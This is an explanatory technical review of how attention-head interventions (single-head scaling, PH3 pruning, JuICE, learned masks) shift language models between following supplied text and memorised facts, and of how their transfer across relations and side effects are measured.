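# Measuring transfer and side effects of head interventions for context faithfulness

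## What is a head intervention, and what would count as success?

A head intervention changes the output of selected attention heads, which are small units inside a language model, while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. Researchers use these interventions mainly to make a model follow a supplied document that conflicts with what the model learned in training, but the same technique can also make a model favor its training over the document.

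Suppose a prompt says "The capital of France is Rome" and then asks for the capital of France, an example from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024). A model can answer "Paris", which it learned in training, or "Rome", which appears in the prompt. What a model learned in training and can state without any supplied text is called its parametric memory, after the parameters, or weights, that store it. A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied text supports one answer and parametric memory supports another. Context faithfulness means answering in line with the supplied text even when it contradicts parametric memory, so the faithful answer here is "Rome".

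The faithful answer is also false, because researchers deliberately put a false sentence in the text. If the text gave Paris as the capital of France, the answer "Paris" could have come from either the text or the model's memory. If the text says Rome instead, the answer shows which source the model used. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) lists two wider uses of the term "knowledge conflict" that don't apply here: contradictions between several supplied passages, and inconsistent answers from a model when a question is reworded.

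Faithfulness matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from documents fetched by a search component. For example, a shop might run such a system over its current price list because the model's training data predates the last price change. If the model still quotes the old price, the search hasn't helped. Hagström, Kim and colleagues argue in *CUB* (2025), a benchmark for techniques that steer how models use supplied text, that retrieval helps only when the model makes adequate use of what the search returns. They also point out that searches return irrelevant pages, which a model should ignore. A model that copies from every page it receives would therefore be faithful but unreliable.

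Models give memorised answers instead of the ones in the supplied text often enough to be a practical problem, at least in the small models on which this research began. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired countries with false capitals in a prompt and asked Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, for the capitals. The model gave the city in the text 26% of the time and the memorised capital 43% of the time. The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more likely the model was to give the memorised capital.

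Whether a model should rely on the document or its memory depends on the use. A document may be out of date or malicious, in which case the user wants the model to rely on memory. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) therefore treat reliance on either source as a legitimate goal in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* and leave the choice to the user.

### What a head adds, and how to take it away

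Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer adds something to that vector:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\ell} = \mathbf{x}^{\ell-1} + \mathbf{a}^{\ell} + \mathbf{m}^{\ell}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ is the sum of the contributions from the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel, and $\mathbf{m}^{\ell}$ is the contribution from its feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. An attention head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's vector. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in much of this work, has 48 layers of 25 heads, or 1,200 in all.

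Because the heads' contributions are added together, an experimenter can multiply one of them by a factor $\alpha$ and leave the others unchanged. A factor of $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing, while $\alpha = 0$ removes the head's contribution, which is called head pruning or zero ablation. Multiplying by any other factor is called head scaling, and a negative factor reverses the head's contribution.

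The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token. The logit margin between two answers is the difference between their logits. If "Rome" has a margin of $d$ over "Paris", the model assigns "Rome" $e^{d}$ times the probability of "Paris".

Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 9 and "Rome" has a logit of 8, so the margin for "Rome" is −1. One head contributes 3 to the logit for "Paris" and 0.5 to the logit for "Rome". Pruning that head leaves "Paris" at 6 and "Rome" at 7.5, a margin of +1.5. Multiplying its output by −0.7, a factor Yu and colleagues chose for one head in Pythia-1.4b, lowers "Paris" to 3.9 and "Rome" to 7.15, which raises the margin to 3.25. A head whose measured effect favours the memorised answer, like this one, is called a memory head, and one that favours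 the answer in the text is called a context head. These labels apply only under particular prompts. Li and colleagues found heads that switched roles when the supplied text became longer and more persuasive.

Real models are more complicated than the example because later layers read the running sum and respond to the change. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the method, describe how later components compensate for a missing head. They also describe redundancy, where two heads do the same job, so removing one has little effect unless the other is removed too. Redundancy partly explains why earlier studies could prune most heads without catastrophic loss. Zeroing a head can also leave later layers with a sum unlike any that occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss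 of the head's function. Replacing the head's output with its average over a dataset, known as mean ablation, reduces that risk.

### Counting the answers

Jin and colleagues, whose method PH3 prunes heads, sort each answer into one of three bins. It matches the memorised fact, it matches the supplied text, or it matches neither. If the counts are $f_m$, $f_c$ and $f_o$, then

$$\text{memory usage rate} = \frac{f_m}{f_m+f_c+f_o}, \qquad \text{context usage rate} = \frac{f_c}{f_m+f_c+f_o}.$$

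The two rates need not add up to 100%, because the model can also give other answers, and the number of these can determine whether an intervention worked. The counts below come from one of Jin and colleagues' experiments and are rounded to a total of 100 answers. The experiment prunes heads in Pythia-6.9B to raise context use, and its texts are short passages about capital cities.

| | Memorised answer | Answer in the text | Other answer | Text's share of the first two |
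|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| After pruning | 34 | 30 | 36 | 47% |

Memory use fell by more than half, and among answers that match either the text or memory, the text's share almost doubled. Yet the user gains five faithful answers per hundred and receives 36 that match neither source. Some of these 36 may be correct answers in a form that the scoring failed to match, and some may be other cities or fragments, but the rates don't distinguish between them. The rates also show only the net change in each category, not how individual answers changed.

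Pruning does not always have this result. When the context was a single false sentence instead of a passage, Jin and colleagues used pruning to raise LLaMA2-7B's context use from 53.7% to 97.4% and reduce its memory use from 46.3% to 1.6%, leaving 1% for all other answers. A fall in memory use is therefore weak evidence of success unless the rates of context use and other answers are reported too.

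The logit margin has the same limitation. In the invented example above, suppose the word "a" has a logit of 7.8 and the pruned head contributes nothing to it. Before pruning, "a" ranks third. After pruning, "Rome" beats "Paris" by 1.5 points, but the model prints "a" because the logit of "Rome" is only 7.5. Margins are useful for finding heads that matter, since they show small effects that don't change the printed answer. Measuring success also requires checking the answers the model prints.

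Usage rates also leave out the irrelevant page. Hagström and colleagues cover it with binary context utilisation, or BCU, which gives each answer a 1 or a 0 according to the kind of text:

- With a relevant text, whether true or false, the answer earns 1 if it matches the text.
- With an irrelevant text, it earns 1 if it matches what the same model answers with no text at all.

The second rule rewards a model for keeping its answer, whether or not that answer is true. A model that wrongly believes Lyon is the capital of France earns a point by repeating "Lyon" after an irrelevant sentence about a comic book. The rule also depends on texts being correctly labelled as irrelevant. In Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries paired with Wikipedia pages, Hagström and colleagues found 244 texts labelled irrelevant (14% of that group) after which at least five of nine models switched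 to the correct answer. Some of those texts probably did contain the answer, and a model lost a point for using it.

An average BCU can hide opposite habits. On the benchmark's simplest dataset, CounterFact, which consists of single-sentence facts with some answers swapped, two unmodified commercial models scored as follows, in per cent:

| | True text | Conflicting text | Irrelevant text | Average |
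|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.4 | 2.6 | 92.4 | 64.8 |

Command A followed every relevant text and almost never kept its own answer when the text was irrelevant. GPT-4.1 mini mostly gave the answer it would have given without the text. Their averages differ by about three points.

Plain accuracy also needs care, because what counts as correct depends on the goal. Li and colleagues count an answer as accurate if it is factually correct when they try to strengthen memory, but if it matches the text when they try to strengthen context use. Command A's perfect score on conflicting texts would be an accuracy of zero if measured against the true facts.

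For questions with longer or variable answers, Jin and colleagues use recall, the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's response. A response can therefore score well even if it is phrased differently from the reference or written as a full sentence. Extra words do not lower the score, so "Paris or possibly Rome" scores full recall whether the reference answer is "Paris" or "Rome".

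### Choosing, tuning and testing

An intervention study uses data in three steps. The researchers first choose the heads, usually by measuring each head's effect on a set of conflict prompts. They then tune the strength of the change, which is the number of heads to prune or the factor to apply. Finally, they test the result. Data are held-out if the researchers did not use them for choosing or tuning.

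| Work | Choosing heads | Tuning strength | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 200 prompts on capitals | the same 200 prompts | 62,992 prompts on capitals; CounterFact |
| Jin and colleagues | prompts on capitals | 200 development samples | capitals, three other relations, Natural Questions |
| Li and colleagues | 4 samples from one dataset | a validation set | that dataset and others in different domains |
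| Hagström and colleagues | CounterFact | 198 validation items from each test dataset | the rest of each test dataset |

Held-out tests differ in how far they depart from the tuning data. The 62,992 prompts of Yu and colleagues pair every country in their list with every city, and the 200 tuning prompts come from the same grid. A test on the full grid shows that the effect extends to new pairings of the same countries and cities, but not whether it extends to other kinds of facts, such as who founded a company. The CounterFact test was much stricter, because Yu and colleagues reused the same head and factor without adjusting them.

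The result in the last row of the table is only partly held-out. Hagström and colleagues ranked heads for PH3 on CounterFact, then selected the pruning configuration that worked best on each test dataset's own validation split. The tuning used no test questions, but the validation questions share their style, topics and answer format, so it still adapted the intervention to each test dataset. The adaptation could be large. For GPT-2 XL in the mode that favours context, the procedure selected 43 heads for CounterFact and two for Natural Questions. A good score on Natural Questions would then show that the CounterFact ranking contains some useful heads, if someone has labelled examples from the new setting to pick them out. A score that shows no harm is even harder to interpret, because the tuning can select a configuration that prunes almost nothing.

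The design is still reasonable, because Hagström and colleagues compare pruning with other techniques and tuned the rival prompts on the same validation splits. This makes the comparison fairer than if they had fitted only some of the methods to the data. It does not show whether an intervention would work for someone who wants to install it once and leave it in place.

### Which questions the tests ask

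Most of these datasets contain only facts that the model already knows. Jin and colleagues first asked the model each question without any text and kept the ones it answered correctly. The filter makes sense because text cannot conflict with a memory the model doesn't have. Hagström and colleagues instead built their version of CounterFact from facts that Pythia-6.9B had memorised, expecting other models to know them too. In a check without supplied text, the share of facts known ranged from 71.8% for GPT-2 XL to 99.6% for Pythia. For GPT-2 XL, more than a quarter of the "conflicts" therefore oppose a fact that the model could not state.

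The filter keeps only facts the model already knows, so the results do not show whether pruning helps or hurts when a document supplies something the model never learned, such as last week's price, as often happens in working retrieval systems. Known facts are also likely to be common ones, and Yu and colleagues found that models are least likely to replace common facts with an answer from the context.

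The scoring further limits what the results show. Hagström and colleagues compare only the first token of the answer with the first token of the expected one. In one of their examples, the text says the band The White Stripes originated in Bristol, and the model Qwen 7B begins its answer with the token "B". That counts as following the text, but so would any other place name whose first token is "B". Similarly, if a text named Rome as the capital of France, a model could open with "Rome", go on to explain that Rome is the capital of Italy and Paris that of France, and still be scored as following the text.

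Yu and colleagues had the model write a whole sentence and searched it for the city's name. This catches answers that come late in the sentence, but it would also count "Rome is not the capital of France" as an answer of "Rome". Li and colleagues require an exact match with the expected answer. All three methods suit questions with a one- or two-word answer, but they don't show what happens over a paragraph.

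### Four demands

An intervention has to transfer, because nobody can collect labelled conflicts for every subject a retrieval system may be asked about. Heads and strengths chosen using conflicts about capital cities must also work on other relations, other ways of contradicting the model, and documents that weren't written for the experiment.

The intervention has to work in free text, because users read sentences and paragraphs. Getting the first token to follow the context is of little use if the model goes back to answering from memory in the next clause or becomes incoherent.

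The intervention should do little harm. The obvious checks are closed-book accuracy (accuracy on questions asked with no supplied text) and behaviour when the supplied text is irrelevant. Tests should also cover abilities unrelated to the conflict, since a head that recalls capitals may also serve other functions. Jin and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of pruning on a model's original capabilities "remains unexplored". Li and colleagues, whose JuICE method rescales heads, partly addressed this gap by including prompts without any conflict in their tests.

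Finally, a head intervention has to beat simpler remedies. These include telling the model in the prompt to rely on the document, and contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing the model's predictions with and without the supplied text. Fine-tuning, or further training on suitable examples, takes more work at the outset but adds little computation when the model runs. The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of alternatives. On CounterFact, Hagström and colleagues followed earlier work and gave the unmodified model no instructions, only the text and a sentence to complete. A better prompt alone then brought most models close to a perfect score on conflicting texts, and they concluded that some of the more elaborate techniques may help only where the original prompt was poor.

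## How are the heads chosen and changed?

A head intervention needs a rule for choosing heads and a rule for changing them. The earliest method finds one influential head and rescales it. Later methods prune dozens of heads, run the model twice, or train an on-off switch for every head.

### Scaling a single head

Yu and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. To choose heads for their test on false capitals, they drew 100 prompts that the model had answered with the city in the text and 100 that it had answered from memory. They sampled evenly across ten frequency bands, based on how often each place appears in the training data.

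They measured each head by head attribution, a technique from earlier research on the inner workings of transformers. The model computes logits by comparing its final vector with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. Because the heads' contributions add up, an experimenter can make the same comparison for one head's vector alone. Let $\mathbf{r}_h$ be the vector that head $h$ adds at the last position, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be the fixed vector for a token. The head's direct contribution to the lead of the memorised answer is

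$$c_h = \mathbf{r}_h\cdot\mathbf{u}_{\text{Paris}} - \mathbf{r}_h\cdot\mathbf{u}_{\text{Rome}}.$$

A head with a positive value is a candidate memory head, and one with a negative value is a candidate context head. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads, so each prompt yields 384 values. These values measure only a head's direct effect on the output, so a head that mainly changes what later heads read can matter a good deal and still have a $c_h$ near zero.

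The attribution values varied from one batch of prompts to the next, so they produced a shortlist of heads rather than a single best one. Yu and colleagues then tried a range of scaling factors on each shortlisted head, using the same 200 prompts, and kept the head and factor that flipped the most answers in the intended direction. They multiplied the head's value vectors, which hold the information the head copies from each token, by the factor $\alpha$ and left the attention weights unchanged. Because the head's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, this also multiplies the output by $\alpha$.

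The best result came from head 7 in layer 15, scaled by a factor of −0.7. On the full set of country and city pairs, the share of answers that matched the text rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model toward memorised answers was harder. Scaling the same head up raised their share only from 43% to 50%, perhaps because the feed-forward blocks store much of the factual knowledge and this intervention does not change them.

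Yu and colleagues also examined which tokens the head's weights promote. Many were geographical, such as "Italian", "Guatemala" and "Kansas", which suggests that the head helps recall places rather than acting as a general switch between memory and text. With another sample of prompts, they found another candidate, head 11 in layer 11, which had a similar effect. They left it out of their main results because its weights had no readable theme.

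The intervention also changed how the model phrased its answers. Scaling raised the number of answers that began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" from 7,961 to 57,440, out of 62,992. Of those 57,440 answers, 92% gave the city in the text. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model copying the prompt's whole sentence, not only from weaker recall of the real capital. Yu and colleagues proposed a similar explanation but did not test it.

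### PH3: patch one head, then prune many

Jin and colleagues built on this work with PH3, short for Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing. They first scored heads with gradients, which measure how a small change in a head's output would affect the model's loss (its error in producing a given answer). For a head with output $\mathbf{H}$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, the score is the average over prompts of

$$\left|\,\mathbf{H}^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{H}}\,\right|.$$

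The product estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly. Jin and colleagues computed the score once with the memorised answer as the target and once with the answer in the text, then subtracted one from the other. Gradient scoring takes little compute because a single backward pass through the model covers every head. They argued that its weakness is that the gradient for one head also reflects the influence of the others.

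PH3 replaces the gradient with path patching, which measures a head's effect by swapping in that head's output from an altered prompt while the other heads stay fixed. When the goal is to strengthen context use, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the conflict prompt ("The capital of France is Rome", then the question) and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a placeholder for an unknown word replaces "Rome", and record the outputs again.
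3. Run the conflict prompt once more. Hold every head at its output from step 1, except head $h$, which receives its output from step 2.
4. Compare the answers' probabilities in steps 1 and 3, and repeat for the next head.

Write $P$ for the probabilities in the original run and $P_h$ for those in the run with head $h$ patched. With $a_c$ as the answer in the text and $a_m$ as the memorised answer, the importance score is

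$$S_c^{h} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P(a_c)-P(a_m)\big)-\big(P_h(a_c)-P_h(a_m)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts. The following invented probabilities show the calculation for two heads on one prompt.

| | Rome | Paris | Rome minus Paris | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | |
| Head A patched | 0.45 | 0.40 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| Head B patched | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.65 | +0.35 |

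Patching head A improves the position of "Rome", so the head's normal output must have weakened it. Its score is −0.30 − 0.05 = −0.35. Patching head B makes "Rome" less likely, so that head's normal output was making it more likely. PH3 ranks all heads from the lowest score to the highest and sets the outputs of the lowest-scoring k per cent to zero, so head A would be among the first zeroed.

To strengthen memory instead, Jin and colleagues corrupted the prompt by replacing the country in both the sentence and the question. They then swapped the two answers in the formula and again pruned the heads with the lowest scores.

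By this definition, a head's score depends on what the corrupted prompt changes. For example, a head might read "France" and add support for "Paris" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Its output barely differs between the conflict prompt and the version without "Rome", so its $S_c$ is close to zero and PH3 leaves it in place. Head attribution would rank the same head as a strong memory head, so the two methods can select different heads for the same purpose.

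Jin and colleagues used 200 development samples to choose k, the percentage of heads to change, from 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15. The best value was usually 5% for knowledge conflicts and 3% for questions with retrieved passages. Five percent is 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL and about 51 of the 1,024 in LLaMA2-7B.

Path patching beat gradient scoring on capitals, the relation used to compute the scores. In Pythia-12B, pruning by gradient scores lowered context use from 40.3% to 19.6%, while pruning by path patching raised it to 76.1%. The advantage was smaller in GPT-J, where context use rose from 62.5% to 88.3% with gradient scores and to 99.3% with path patching. Path patching takes more compute because each head needs its own run on each prompt.

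Scoring still differs from pruning. Scoring changes one head at a time, replacing its output with one the model produced on a similar prompt and holding the other heads fixed. Pruning sets the outputs of dozens of heads to zero at once and lets the remaining heads' outputs change in response. A head's score is therefore an imperfect guide to the effect of pruning it along with 50 others.

### JuICE: store the outputs, then run again

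Li and colleagues showed that the reaction of other heads and the form of the prompt can change a ranking of heads. They compared prompts without conflict to prompts with two kinds of conflict. A substitution conflict swaps the answer in a single sentence. A coherent conflict gives a whole passage supporting the false answer, such as one praising Beijing as the cultural and political heart of France.

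One experiment on Gemma, a small open model from Google, zeroed the attention block, the feed-forward block or both in each of 26 layers. Nearly every removal made the memorised answer less likely when there was no conflict, and more likely when the prompt included a coherent passage. Only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block raised the answer's probability under all three kinds of prompt when removed, and no complete layer did.

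Single heads were no more consistent. Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the text's answer in substitution conflicts, then removed the same heads in coherent conflicts:

| Head (layer, number) | Change in substitution conflicts | Change in coherent conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
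| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads pushed the model's answer away from the text when it was a sentence and toward the text when it was a passage. Li and colleagues call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that one head can contribute both to answers from the context and to answers from memory, and its input determines which contribution dominates.

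They illustrated how such a head could arise with a two-layer toy transformer that has one head per layer and performs two tasks. One task is to recall a fact about a subject. The other is to repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which is a simple form of copying from context. The head in layer 1 marks each position with the token that came before it. The head in layer 2 uses these marks to find the word to copy, but it also attends to the subject and produces the associated fact. If a prompt calls for both, the copied answer wins when

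$$e^{C_1}C_3 > e^{C_2}C_4.$$

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the layer 2 head attends to the word to copy and to the subject, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes each answer. Li and colleagues proved that ordinary training on two sensible tasks can produce this head, with its mixed roles, in a simplified version of the model. The evidence that mixed roles occur in a real language model comes from the measurements in Gemma.

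Mixed roles cause trouble when several heads are changed in one pass. Removing an early head alters the input of a later one, which may then switch from copying to recall. Li and colleagues observed a loss of this kind in Gemma on coherent conflicts, where they wanted the memorised answer. The probability of that answer was 0.03 in the unmodified model, 0.12 after they removed the head whose removal helped most, and 0.24 after they removed the top three. It fell to 0.14 after they removed the top ten, although removing each of those heads alone had helped.

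Their remedy is JuICE, short for Just Run Twice. It selects heads by the following rule:

1. Take a few facts and write each one as a prompt without conflict, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict.
2. For each head, add to its output several positive and several negative multiples of itself, one at a time, and measure the change in the probability of the desired answer.
3. Sum the changes for each kind of prompt, keeping positive and negative scaling separate.
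4. Discard any head with a negative sum for any kind of prompt.
5. Add up the remaining sums across the kinds of prompt, and keep the top $K$ heads for positive scaling and the top $K$ for negative scaling.

Li and colleagues used four samples to select the heads. They set $K$ to 5 in the smaller models and 10 in the larger ones, so the method changes at most 20 heads. Unlike PH3, their method lets the outputs of later heads change when it alters one head during selection.

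When the model answers a question, JuICE first runs it without changes and stores the outputs of the selected heads. It then runs the model again on the same prompt and adds a multiple of each stored output to that head's new output:

$$\mathbf{H}^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{H}^{\text{second run}} + \beta\,\mathbf{H}^{\text{first run}}.$$

Li and colleagues used validation data to choose $\beta$, from 0 to 5 for heads with positive scaling and from 0 to −3 for heads with negative scaling.

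An invented example, modelled on the toy transformer, shows why storing the outputs helps. Suppose we want the answer "Paris" despite a text that names Rome. In the first run, a late head adds 4 to the logit for "Rome" and 1 to the logit for "Paris". Zeroing an earlier head stops the copying, and the late head then adds 0 to "Rome" and 3 to "Paris". A single-pass method that zeroes both heads removes this new support for "Paris". JuICE with $\beta=-1$ also zeroes the early head, but it subtracts the late head's stored output from its new one, so the late head contributes 0 − 4 = −4 to "Rome" and 3 − 1 = 2 to "Paris".

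Li and colleagues built a variant of JuICE called JuNE (Just Run Once) to isolate the benefit of the second run. JuNE selects the same heads but scales them in a single pass. In Gemma, JuICE was about 20 percentage points more accurate than JuNE on coherent conflicts when the goal was to follow the model's memory. Unlike pruning, JuICE needs a second pass through the model and extra computer memory for the stored outputs.

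### Learned masks: choose the heads together

The methods so far score heads one at a time, even when they change several. Learning a mask instead gives every head a switch and trains all the switches together while the model's weights stay fixed. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to favour any token that has already appeared in the prompt. For example, after the sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", a model asked for the capital of Nigeria becomes more likely to answer "Moscow" or "Berlin".

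The published searches aimed to reduce copying from the prompt, which is the opposite of context faithfulness. Their results are therefore evidence about the search procedure, but not about gains in faithfulness. The same procedure can maximise the margin between any two answers, so a search for faithfulness would reward the answer in the text over the memorised one.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, applied the same kind of search to 19 relations. In their version, each head $i$ has a trainable number $\theta_i$. At every training step, the search adds random noise $g_i$ and computes

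$$m_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_i+g_i}{\tau}\right)>\tfrac12, \quad \text{otherwise } 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $m_i = 1$ zeroes the head. The temperature $\tau$ does not affect whether a head is on or off, since the condition holds whenever $\theta_i+g_i$ is positive. It controls how smoothly the training signal varies around the threshold. A hard switch has no useful gradient, so the search uses the switch when it runs the model and the smooth sigmoid when it computes gradients. Researchers call this combination a Gumbel-sigmoid gate with a straight-through estimator.

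Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[M_{\text{masked}}-M_{\text{original}}\big]+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\theta_i).$$

$M$ is the logit margin of the correct answer over the distracting one, and $N$ is the number of heads. With this type of noise, $\sigma(\theta_i)$ is the probability that the search switches head $i$ off at a given step. The second term is therefore a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the expected share of heads switched off, and a head stays on the list only if removing it improves the margin by enough to outweigh the added penalty.

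Joint training can find combinations that scoring heads one at a time misses, such as a pair of redundant heads, because it samples many combinations and can reward removing both. Niu and colleagues made this argument against PH3 and reported better results with their masks. Joint training requires a training run with more settings to choose, and it may not find the best set. Zheng and Shi trained for 450 steps on a single relation and 650 steps on mixtures.

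Researchers also differ in how they turn the trained switches into a final list of heads. Niu and colleagues let training determine the number of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they obtained 30 for the official languages of countries, 36 for capitals and 110 for matching products to companies. Zheng and Shi ranked heads by their trained scores and always removed the top 80. They chose 80 after trying 20, 40, 60 and 80, so the best setting was the largest they tested.

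All of these scores use a single answer token. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to whole sentences. It compares the average log-probability per token of the sentence in the context with that of the model's response without any context. After training, it drops the noise and fixes each switch by the sign of its trained number. The trained mask therefore accounts for more than the first word of a reply, which is the part that most of the other methods optimise.

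### How these choices affect transfer

The four main procedures differ in how they score heads, how many they change and what they do to them.

| | Scoring | Heads changed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One at a time, by direct contribution and then by trial | 1 of 384 in Pythia-1.4b | Multiply by −0.7 |
| PH3 | One at a time, with other heads fixed | Usually 5%, or 60 of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL | Set to zero |
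| JuICE | One at a time, with other heads free to react | Up to 10 or 20, depending on the model | Add a multiple of the stored output |
| Zheng and Shi | All together | 80 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B | Set to zero |

The selection data limit what a ranking can show. Prompts about capitals cannot separate a head that recalls places from one that recalls facts in general, since both would score well. JuICE's filter removes heads that help with one form of conflict and hurt with another, but Li and colleagues used only samples about capitals to select heads for strengthening memory. Zheng and Shi's mixed search covered 19 relations but only one form of prompt, a true statement about one subject followed by an incomplete statement about another. Neither design selects for consistency across both relations and forms of conflict.

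Zheng and Shi also found that selecting heads on mixed data did less damage to factual recall. They tested the model on separate relation prompts without a distracting sentence and counted an answer as correct if it was among the three most likely tokens. The unmodified model scored 82.9%. It scored 84.1% after they removed the 80 heads from the mixed search, but 72.2% after they removed 80 heads selected on capitals alone. They suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads the model needs to recall ordinary facts of that kind, whereas a head must help across many relations to rank highly in a mixed search.

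The best number of heads to remove may also not carry over between tasks. On Natural Questions, PH3 raised recall most when it removed 3% of heads, in all three models that Jin and colleagues tested. Recall was lower at 5%, the usual choice for conflicts about capitals, so using that setting on retrieved passages without retuning would lose part of the gain. Jin and colleagues define the settings 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15 as percentages of heads, but Li and colleagues, who ran PH3 for comparison with JuICE, describe them as numbers of heads. If that description is literal, their version removed at most 15 heads from LLaMA2-7B, while the original settings allow about 154.

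Zeroing and scaling carry different risks when a head's role changes. Let $d$ be the margin of the text's answer over the memorised one, and let $c$ be the head's net contribution to the memorised answer. If later layers do not react, multiplying the head's output by $\alpha$ gives a new margin of

$$d' = d + (1-\alpha)\,c.$$

Zeroing adds $c$ to the margin, and a factor of −0.7 adds $1.7c$, so the negative factor can overcome a stronger memory. But if the head supports the text's answer on some new relation, $c$ is negative and the same factor does 1.7 times as much harm as zeroing. Yu and colleagues used larger negative factors in other models, −2.8 in Pythia-2.8b and −6.8 in GPT-2 XL, which make the effect of a wrongly chosen head 3.8 and 7.8 times as large as zeroing does.

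Zeroing has no strength to tune for each head, but it is not a neutral change. Zheng and Shi compared it with a gentler intervention, replacing the selected heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the same prompt without the distracting sentence. The replacement recovered 60% of the margin lost to the distraction. Zeroing the same heads recovered 146% on average in their main test, which pushed the model further toward the correct answer than it had been without the distracting sentence.

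## Do heads found on one relation work on others?

Intervening on heads chosen on one relation usually shifts the model's answers on other relations in the same direction, but less strongly. A relation is a type of fact, such as the capital of a country or the maker of a product. The evidence for transfer is best for interventions on dozens of heads. Interventions on one or two heads have worked poorly on subjects other than those used to find the heads.

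Yu and colleagues reported an early failure to transfer. Scaling a single head had worked well on capitals, but when they applied the same head and factor to CounterFact, whose facts cover many relations, they concluded that the mechanism "doesn't necessarily generalize well". This fits their finding that the head's weights mostly promote place names. A further limit, noted in *Memory vs. Context*, is that Yu and colleagues established their main effects with one prompt template and one dataset.

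### PH3 beyond capitals

Jin and colleagues built a test of transfer into their main experiment on PH3. They scored heads only on single-sentence conflicts about capitals. They then pruned those heads in eight models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and tested the models on capitals and on four further datasets:

- capitals again, but in passages that GPT-3.5 wrote around the false claim
- the official language of a country or city
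- the country in which a city lies
- the continent in which a country lies

Their headline result is an average rise of 38.5 percentage points in context use. It comes from single sentences about capitals, the setting that supplied the scores, so it is not evidence of transfer. Jin and colleagues list the other results model by model without averaging them. Averaging those lists, with equal weight for each of the eight models, gives the following context usage rates, in per cent:

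| Dataset | Before pruning | After pruning | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, single sentence | 50.3 | 88.8 | 38.5 | 77 |
| Capitals, passage | 39.6 | 69.2 | 29.6 | 49 |
| Country of a city | 62.5 | 87.6 | 25.1 | 67 |
| Official language | 72.7 | 86.7 | 13.9 | 51 |
| Continent of a country | 71.5 | 79.5 | 8.0 | 28 |

The last column corrects for the different starting points. It divides the average gain by the largest average gain the models could have made:

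$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{100-\text{before}}.$$

The correction matters most for official languages. LLaMA2-13B already followed the text 98.4% of the time on that dataset, so pruning could add at most 1.6 points. The average gain for official languages is about a third of the gain for capitals, but about two thirds when each is measured as a share of the possible gain.

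Transfer was common. Excluding single sentences about capitals, context use rose in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. The size of the change varied widely. On passages about capitals, context use rose from 4.0% to 73.4% in LLaMA2-7B but fell from 35.4% to 33.3% in Pythia-12B.

The other fall, in OPT-1.3B, was much larger and accounts for most of the poor average on continents. Context use dropped from 80.8% to 44.1%, and more than half of the answers after pruning matched neither the text nor the memorised fact. Without that model, the average gain on continents is 14.3 points, or 48% of the possible gain, which is close to the result for official languages. Someone using PH3 would have discovered the problem with OPT-1.3B only by testing it on continents.

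PH3 can also push models toward their memory, but the relations then rank differently. Calculated in the same way, pruning achieved 87% of the possible gain in memory use on capitals, 61% on official languages, 37% on continents and 27% on countries. For passages about capitals, the figure is 69%, excluding OPT-2.7B, whose memory and context figures appear to be swapped. Among the three new relations, the country of a city had the best result for following the text and the worst for following memory. PH3 prunes a different set of heads for each goal, and good transfer by one set does not imply good transfer by the other.

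The way heads are chosen also affects transfer. Jin and colleagues ran the same tests with heads scored by gradients instead of path patching. Averaged over the eight models, context use rose by 5.2 points on capitals, 9.0 on passages about capitals and 11.5 on countries, but fell by about one point on official languages and on continents. So pruning some heads that matter for capitals is not enough to get PH3's results on other relations.

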